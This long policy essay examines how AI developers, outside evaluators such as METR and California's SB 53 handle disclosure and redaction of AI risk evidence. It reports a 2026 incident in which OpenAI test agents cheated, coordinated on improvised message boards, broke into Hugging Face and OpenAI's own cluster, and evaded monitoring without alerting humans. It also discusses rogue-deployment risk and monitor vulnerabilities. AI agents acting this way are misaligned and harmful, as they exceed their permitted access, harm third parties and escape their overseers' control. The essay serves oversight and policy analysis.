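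*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, discloses capability more accidentally. To show that very hard tasks had driven the agents to cheat, it reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. A rival can infer that OpenAI's models had between them solved the other 700 tasks, or 78%, at least once. This isn't a score for any one model, since it combines several models and an unknown number of attempts, but it is still fairly precise information about capability.

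The outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This was both a safety finding and a capability disclosure, because testing one copy of the model at a time would have underestimated what the model could do.

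Readers still can't work out how common the behavior was, because OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these tests and the report gives no exact total. About 6% of agents used the message board if there were 20,000, but only about 1.3% did if there were 90,000. More usefully, the investigators reported that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

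That figure helps correct the impression readers might get from OpenAI's summary, which quotes several agents that refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. The quotations are genuine, and OpenAI didn't claim they were typical, but a reader who saw only those quotations could easily overestimate the agents' restraint. The investigators found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. They found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that even considered it.

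### What the reports left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report omitted the prompt it had given the agents. The report also contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems. The complaint about messages is a little unfair, because OpenAI quoted several in its summary. The missing prompt matters more because readers can't tell how far an agent strayed from its instructions without knowing what they were. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that agents were clearly told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

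OpenAI disclosed some embarrassing facts. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such warnings, so readers don't fully know why the response failed.

OpenAI was more protective of information about how it builds and runs its models. It could redact any non-public information from the outside report, except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantitative details and context about how the main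 model was trained and used. One agent's name ends in "[big]" because OpenAI considered the original ending intellectual property.

These redactions seem to have done little harm to the main conclusions. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the text. A paraphrase still shows that an agent knew it was breaking the rules, and "big" is enough to explain why that agent took over work from another agent with less budget left. The missing training context is a more serious loss for anyone who wants to know where the behavior came from.

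Readers probably lost more information to OpenAI's limits on the scope of the investigation than to its redactions. OpenAI restricted the investigators to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, in which agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. For those events, the public has only OpenAI's account. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope, so the two reports support each other only where they overlap.

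Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

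The methods appendix omits the prompts, as Cotra has acknowledged. This matters more than it would in a report based on human reading, because the investigators said that different prompts gave somewhat better results. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the analysis without the transcripts, but with the prompts they could have checked whether the wording encouraged a lenient reading.

The investigators said they had worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September about the restrictions on independent investigators. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over evidence because, as far as they knew, everyone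 who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent.

Still, OpenAI gave more access than it had first agreed to. It initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in drafts that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly every transcript from agents that had used the main board. Platformer noted that the law did not require OpenAI to publish this much detail.

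### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

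Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

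The August investigation fell well short of this:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main internal model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most missing a little activity |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Test whether agents would do something worse | Out of scope |
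| Search training data for the cause | Out of scope |
| Judge the planned remedies | Out of scope |

Interviews also require staff who feel free to talk, and OpenAI may have made that harder in October when it dismissed researchers who had dealt with METR.

In its proposal, METR also suggested that narrower investigations could give the public and others the basic facts sooner than a full investigation, which could take weeks or months. This division is sensible because explaining the cause of an incident often involves training methods, while giving the basic facts seldom does. However, the cause might be the most useful part for other developers.

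In its own published explanation of the cause, OpenAI reported that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. It also said that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody checked these claims in the August investigation. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. This is a reason not to rely too much on monitoring next time, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim about July.

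Painter's Senate testimony addressed whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, another question the August investigation had excluded. He discussed risks from agents across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. An evaluator that has worked with several developers can answer the question of a wider pattern better than any one of them, since each developer mostly knows about its own failures.

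### The comparison with software flaws

OpenAI followed the usual practice of withholding details of the software flaws its agents had exploited until a fix was ready. The flaws were in Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test environments. On July 21 it said only that the flaw was in "third-party software" and that it had told the maker. It named the program a week later. Before describing the flaws at length in August, it worked with the maker, JFrog, to reproduce them and check the patches.

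The same method did not work for the agents' behavior, because blocking one route did not stop them from looking for others. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of its copy of Artifactory. It blocked the route they had used, reported the flaw to JFrog the next day, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8, agents were back on the internet by another route and had a new message board.

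There is no software patch for that tendency, but OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task seems impossible. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less likely. But if 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have tried, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten, and the main message board in July began with a message from a single agent.

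A developer can also withdraw the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, restricted researchers' access to it, and stopped work on the models derived from it. That reduced the immediate danger, but it also prevented outside investigators from running the model to see what else it might do. METR's proposal would require a safer arrangement, such as letting investigators use a dangerous model in a closely guarded environment.

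For most software flaws, one maker can issue a fix for everyone. But a behavior that comes from common training methods may appear in several companies' models, and each company has to find and correct it separately. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. Waiting for a fix before publishing could leave those companies exposed for months, or indefinitely if nobody fully solves the problem.

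Outsiders often find software flaws and can publish them if the maker does nothing. When a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, usually only the company finds the problem, so no outsider can set a deadline for disclosing it.

Developers can still withhold the working details of an attack until the affected software is safe, and meanwhile report that their agents cooperated without permission and attacked a third party. Even that report carries some risk, because it may give criminals the idea of organizing agents in the same way. OpenAI warned that criminals might do this, and that other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. If OpenAI is right about those models, defenders have little time to prepare, and keeping the general idea secret wouldn't protect them for long.

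### A pause with only one account

OpenAI had already suspended some training in August to improve its security. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The only account of this second incident is OpenAI's, since no outside victim has published records and no outside investigator has reported on what the model did.

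"Limited" could describe a few harmless requests to a website or a connection that the model could have used to attack somebody. The pause is some evidence that the incident was serious, because stopping work on its best models for 11 days is expensive for OpenAI. But the company may also have become more cautious since July, when it restarted its cyber tests only two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell which explains the longer pause in September. A short investigation of what the model reached, and which safeguards were on, could help answer that without revealing how OpenAI trained the model.

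## Can an outside evaluator see the evidence and publish only its conclusions?

A developer can let an outside evaluator study confidential evidence and publish only its conclusions. The public then gets an account that doesn't come from the developer, and rivals learn much less than they would from the evidence. But people who can't see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's judgment, so it matters who chose the evaluator, what the developer let it see and who controlled the final text.

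Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the information behind them could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. They could do so without the public learning much, so the value to everyone else depends on what they are allowed to publish.

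### Who can say no

METR's recent work with Anthropic has gone through roughly six steps, with the power to block them divided between the two sides:

| Step | What happens | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer provides data, documents and interviews, and sometimes models | The developer, which can refuse any request |
| Private draft | The evaluator analyzes the material and writes up its findings | The evaluator, which controls its methods and conclusions |
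| Developer's review | The developer looks for errors and confidential material | The evaluator, which decides what corrections to accept |
| Redaction | The developer removes non-public information | The developer; the evaluator can object but can't overrule it |
| Redaction statement | The evaluator tells readers whether the developer cut anything and whether the findings depend on it | The evaluator, though it can't reveal what the developer cut |
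| Publication | The evaluator publishes the report | The evaluator, under the newer terms; the developer, under some older ones |

The developer has the most power at the beginning, because if it refuses access there is no finding to redact. This happened during the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so the public at least knows that nobody outside the company has verified the split.

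### METR's first reviews

An early redaction statement appeared in an online comment by Lucas Sato of METR, after METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Sato listed the redactions as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist", in which a company confirms assumptions that the evaluator can't check for itself. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

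METR went much further in October of that year, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, a draft review by its own Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from its tests of the models' behavior. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist and asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. It asked, for example, about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR published the checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

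Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions themselves. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons matched the redactions, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small and clearly marked. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly have benefited from this information.

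Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The other item detailed how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the missing information, and the final public report mentioned that Anthropic had shared it with METR. Readers didn't get the estimate, but they knew that it existed, that an outside evaluator had seen it, and which argument it supported.

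The private exchange also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. A few of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the drop in the totals. If METR had published only its final review, without these counts, readers would not have known how much the company's argument had needed fixing.

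In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the report as METR first received it on February 11, and the other covered a revised version from March 3. METR recommended the first review to readers. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was concerned that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests, and it mentioned some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed.

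METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator of an internal model has no record of public use to draw on, so its conclusions depend more on confidential evidence, and readers have less public experience to compare them with.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the company's in-house research tests and staff survey. The review acknowledges that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers saw no blacked-out text, but they could check less of the argument than if Anthropic had included the evidence and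 redacted a few numbers. A redaction statement that covers only marked cuts can therefore make a report look more open than it is.

METR found the published evidence inadequate. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. Six months later, METR's main finding about Anthropic was that something like this was already happening.

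### Four companies in one report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, METR's pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

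METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

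The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than some previous arrangements, under which it needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

METR openly described what it had given up in return. It allowed silent withdrawals and some unmarked redactions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Dropping a claim one can't defend is reasonable, but METR made these decisions knowing that it wanted the companies to take part again, and readers can't see which claims it dropped.

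### The terms since October 2026

METR's approach to risk assessment, published on October 14, includes rules on transparency. Under these rules, METR had the right to disclose in its November work whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A developer that accepts these terms can still remove evidence, but it can't hide that important evidence is missing.

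The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

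The new terms did not cover Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment section, which had begun before the announcement, so Anthropic still had a veto over it. Anthropic cut nothing from that review, but it cut a great deal from the November assessment, where the terms were more favorable to METR. How much a developer wants to remove depends mostly on the subject, though the contract limits what it may remove.

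### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The subject in November was AI R&D acceleration, the speedup in AI research and development that comes from using AI to do it. METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

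METR called its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It received measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and from the reinforcement learning that follows. It also saw how much computing power was used in each area, scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

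METR did not try out the unreleased models. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to do so, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. The November assessment therefore depended more on records Anthropic produced than the four-company pilot did, in which METR ran its own tests on internal models. This was reasonable for a study of how quickly the company was improving its models over two and a half years, since a few weeks with the latest model would have revealed little about the trend.

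METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, which would mean that Anthropic now makes just under 16 months or three years of progress, at that earlier pace, in a year.

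The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also varied its methods, including its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

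The estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from every developer. METR thought the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened. Anthropic's best models also now solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

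### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

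The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because programming a single idea took a day or two, but that with AI's help they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both can be right, since more researchers with better tools will run more experiments, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

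AI was mostly helping people rather than working alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that it might do so soon. This matters when extrapolating from the current pace, because a system that can do the most important work by itself could be copied many times.

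### What METR could and could not show

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. (Algorithmic progress means getting better models from the same amount of computing power.) The gaps affect some of a reader's questions much more than others:

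| A reader's question | What METR published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | Scores on the capability index, including those of internal models | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | The estimate of about 80%, some remarks by staff and informal polls | Some of the evidence for and against other explanations, and figures for each stage of training |
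| Will it continue? | The conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts |

The information Anthropic let METR publish is perhaps more surprising than the redactions. The assessment shows how capable the internal models were and when most employees could first use them. METR's own staff treat these facts as highly confidential, and rivals could use them to work out how far ahead Anthropic was. The most important redactions seem to concern how Anthropic gets its results and what it expects next. Disclosing capabilities in some detail while protecting methods fits Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions.

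The missing forecasts are harder to excuse than the missing methods. A forecast can reveal a schedule or a planned model, but a company could give a range for next year's pace without explaining how it will achieve it. Details of bottlenecks are a harder case. If Anthropic's progress were about to slow because it lacked a particular kind of training data, the public would want to know about the slowdown, but explaining it would also tell rivals which data Anthropic needed.

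### Redactions that are hard to describe

METR said that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information that Anthropic had asked it to remove. Suppose, for example, a developer discovers that a measurement taken early in training, using little compute, predicts very accurately how good the finished model will be. An evaluator concludes from a graph of this measurement that progress is speeding up. The evaluator could say which measurement the redacted graph showed, but that would tell every rival what to measure. Calling it "a key intermediate measure" would keep the secret, but readers couldn't judge whether the measurement was a good basis for the conclusion.

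The same problem arises when something's existence is secret. An evaluator can't mention a forecast for an unannounced model without revealing that the model exists. The CIA faced this problem with its records on the Glomar Explorer.

METR said that the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so some of the descriptions must be very general. Without describing a hidden item, an evaluator could still say how strongly it affected their view, in which direction, and how much their team disagreed about it. Readers would then know whether the conclusion depended on one secret graph or on ten weaker pieces of evidence. Even this might reveal something if there were only one or two hidden items, but it would usually be safer than describing them.

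Some redactions may also be needed only briefly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of his company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own graph in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

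METR had seen pretraining measurements at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether this graph was among the evidence Anthropic had redacted a month earlier. If it was, Anthropic no longer needed to keep it secret once a rival had published the same thing. Evaluators could plan for this by agreeing with developers on a date when each redaction expires unless the developer gives a reason to renew it.

### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

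How far METR's conclusion should change readers' minds depends on how much they trust METR. For example, a reader might think there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the report raises the reader's estimate to 63%. A more skeptical reader, who would expect the same report 60% of the time if the doubling had happened and 40% if it hadn't, should move only from 30% to 39%. If METR could publish all its evidence, both readers could study it, and their trust in METR would matter much less.

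METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, so a skeptic might expect it to be biased in the company's favor. METR's finding that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low would fit that bias, so readers should want good evidence for it. It is harder to tell whether the finding that the pace of progress had doubled favors Anthropic. The finding was awkward for the company, which had told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up its research.

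The redacted evidence may be stronger than the public evidence, but it is probably not decisive. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it is stronger, and there is some reason to agree, because Anthropic removed what would help rivals go faster, and evidence of what has sped up research is especially likely to help them. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

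The published ranges also suggest that the redacted evidence did not let METR estimate the speed of progress very precisely. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 takes that evidence into account, yet it is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 from the capability index. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first is METR's judgment about what would surprise it and the second is a statistical calculation. The redacted evidence was perhaps more useful for understanding why progress had sped up and whether anything was likely to stop it.

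At least one reader, Cotra, drew a useful conclusion without relying on the redacted evidence. She works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work. She read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Within days, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its expectations. Cotra knows more about METR's methods than most readers do, so her success doesn't prove that the public report was enough for everyone.

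Conclusions also tend to lose their qualifications as they spread. An Associated Press article, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks whose results a computer or a person can easily grade, and METR was uncertain how far the gains carried over to messier real-world work. A careful reader can find that distinction in METR's text, but can't check from the public evidence how much the gains differ between the two kinds of work.

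### Goodwill and good faith

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse it next time. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to hold back even if the company never threatens it. One reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That was probably true during the pilot. Now that Anthropic has publicly promised independent assessments, falling out with METR would do it more harm than it would have then, since people would notice if METR left.

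Personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that a member of its November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur because evaluators and developers need many of the same rare skills. An evaluator can disclose them, as METR did, but can't easily avoid them by hiring differently.

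The evaluator also relies on the company to answer honestly. In 2025 METR conceded that its review practices would not work against a developer that was trying to game them. An assurance checklist helps a little, because a company that could otherwise mislead the evaluator by leaving something out has to put a false answer in writing, where an employee who knows better may see it. The checklist would help more if METR could publish the answers, because far more employees would then read them.

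An evaluator with access like an employee's should need to trust the company less. They can search its systems, where they may find a problem that nobody thought to mention, and compare what managers say with what engineers wrote at the time. However, six people can't read everything in a company the size of Anthropic. They also have to know what to look for, and they will usually have to learn that from the company's staff.

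Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators need expertise in assessing advanced models and should be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. If two organizations are equally qualified, it has a reason to prefer the one known for gentler reports.

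Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to depend on one friendly organization, provided that some of their questions overlap. If METR looks only at misalignment and SecureBio only at biology, neither can show that the other was too lenient. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test lets a second evaluator check the first one's result without the public having to see the model. For the November assessment, this would mean giving another team the redacted data and having it make its own estimate before reading METR's.

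### Keeping an evaluator's secrets safe

Each evaluator that receives confidential evidence adds another place it can leak from. METR has strict rules about what its staff may say, but it also has to protect its computers. In March 2026, two months before the near miss with its transcript database, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account. According to METR's August security post, they spent a large amount of its credit.

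METR believes attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and it increased its security spending in response. The theft was mainly a financial loss. The exposed database is more worrying for developers, because an evaluator that works with four companies may hold secrets from all of them while having far less money for security than any one of them. This risk is a reasonable argument for limiting what an evaluator can take away, but a poor one for limiting what it can see.

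The October arrangement partly separates these two things. Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and a place to work, so the team can examine sensitive material without copying it to METR's systems. But this means the evaluators do more of their work on equipment owned by the company they are evaluating, and Anthropic may be able to see which files they open. They can still keep their draft conclusions on METR's computers, since a leak of those drafts would do less damage than a leak of the evidence.

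## What must governments be told, and what can be kept from them?

An evaluator such as METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, but a government can make disclosure compulsory. Laws on advanced AI usually require the developer to publish a document with sensitive details removed and to send other information confidentially to an authority. A company worried about rivals reading its report has much less reason to withhold it from an official who must keep it secret. But this only helps if the developer has to send something informative and somebody in the government can understand it and keep it safe.

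### California's two channels

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor under the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and that government bodies are meant to check the companies' claims.

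The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out who receives what:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days |
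| Report on a new model | The public | By the time the developer releases it |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

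The law requires a developer's framework to cover internal models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a developer must explain its safeguards before releasing a new model or using it extensively in-house. But the developer must publish a report on an individual model only when it makes that model available to others, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never intended to release, would never require a public report.

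A developer can redact the documents it publishes under the law, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the full text for five years. That exception is sensible, because a description can reveal the secret, as METR found in November, but it also lets the developer decide how little to say about what it removed.

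These rules apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR itself published its assessment of Anthropic, under a private agreement, so Anthropic probably had no legal duty to explain what it removed from that report.

The internal-use summaries are more secret than anything else the state receives. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The summaries, incident reports and reports from employees are all exempt from public-records requests. The law expressly allows officials to share the two kinds of reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security, but it gives no such express permission for the summaries. From January 1, 2027, the office must also publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year, but it does not have to publish anything about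 the summaries.

Legislators had planned to make this information public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, late amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum equals about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on market estimates for the second quarter of 2026.

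### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently was none of them. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits the term to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

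According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state office that receives these reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributed the gap partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI might therefore have had to report deception by its agents, but only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish within 15 days.

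In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster. OpenAI also asked for stronger rules to stop models from defeating internal security, but the state wouldn't learn through those rules when that security had failed.

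A broader definition would bring in more minor incidents, and the state would have to sort through them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to do this among the choices California still has to make. But a report that a model reached the internet without permission can fit on a page and needn't explain how the company trained the model. The form set out in the law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved.

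### Does anybody check?

Critics say SB 53 demands too little of companies and risks creating needless paperwork. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

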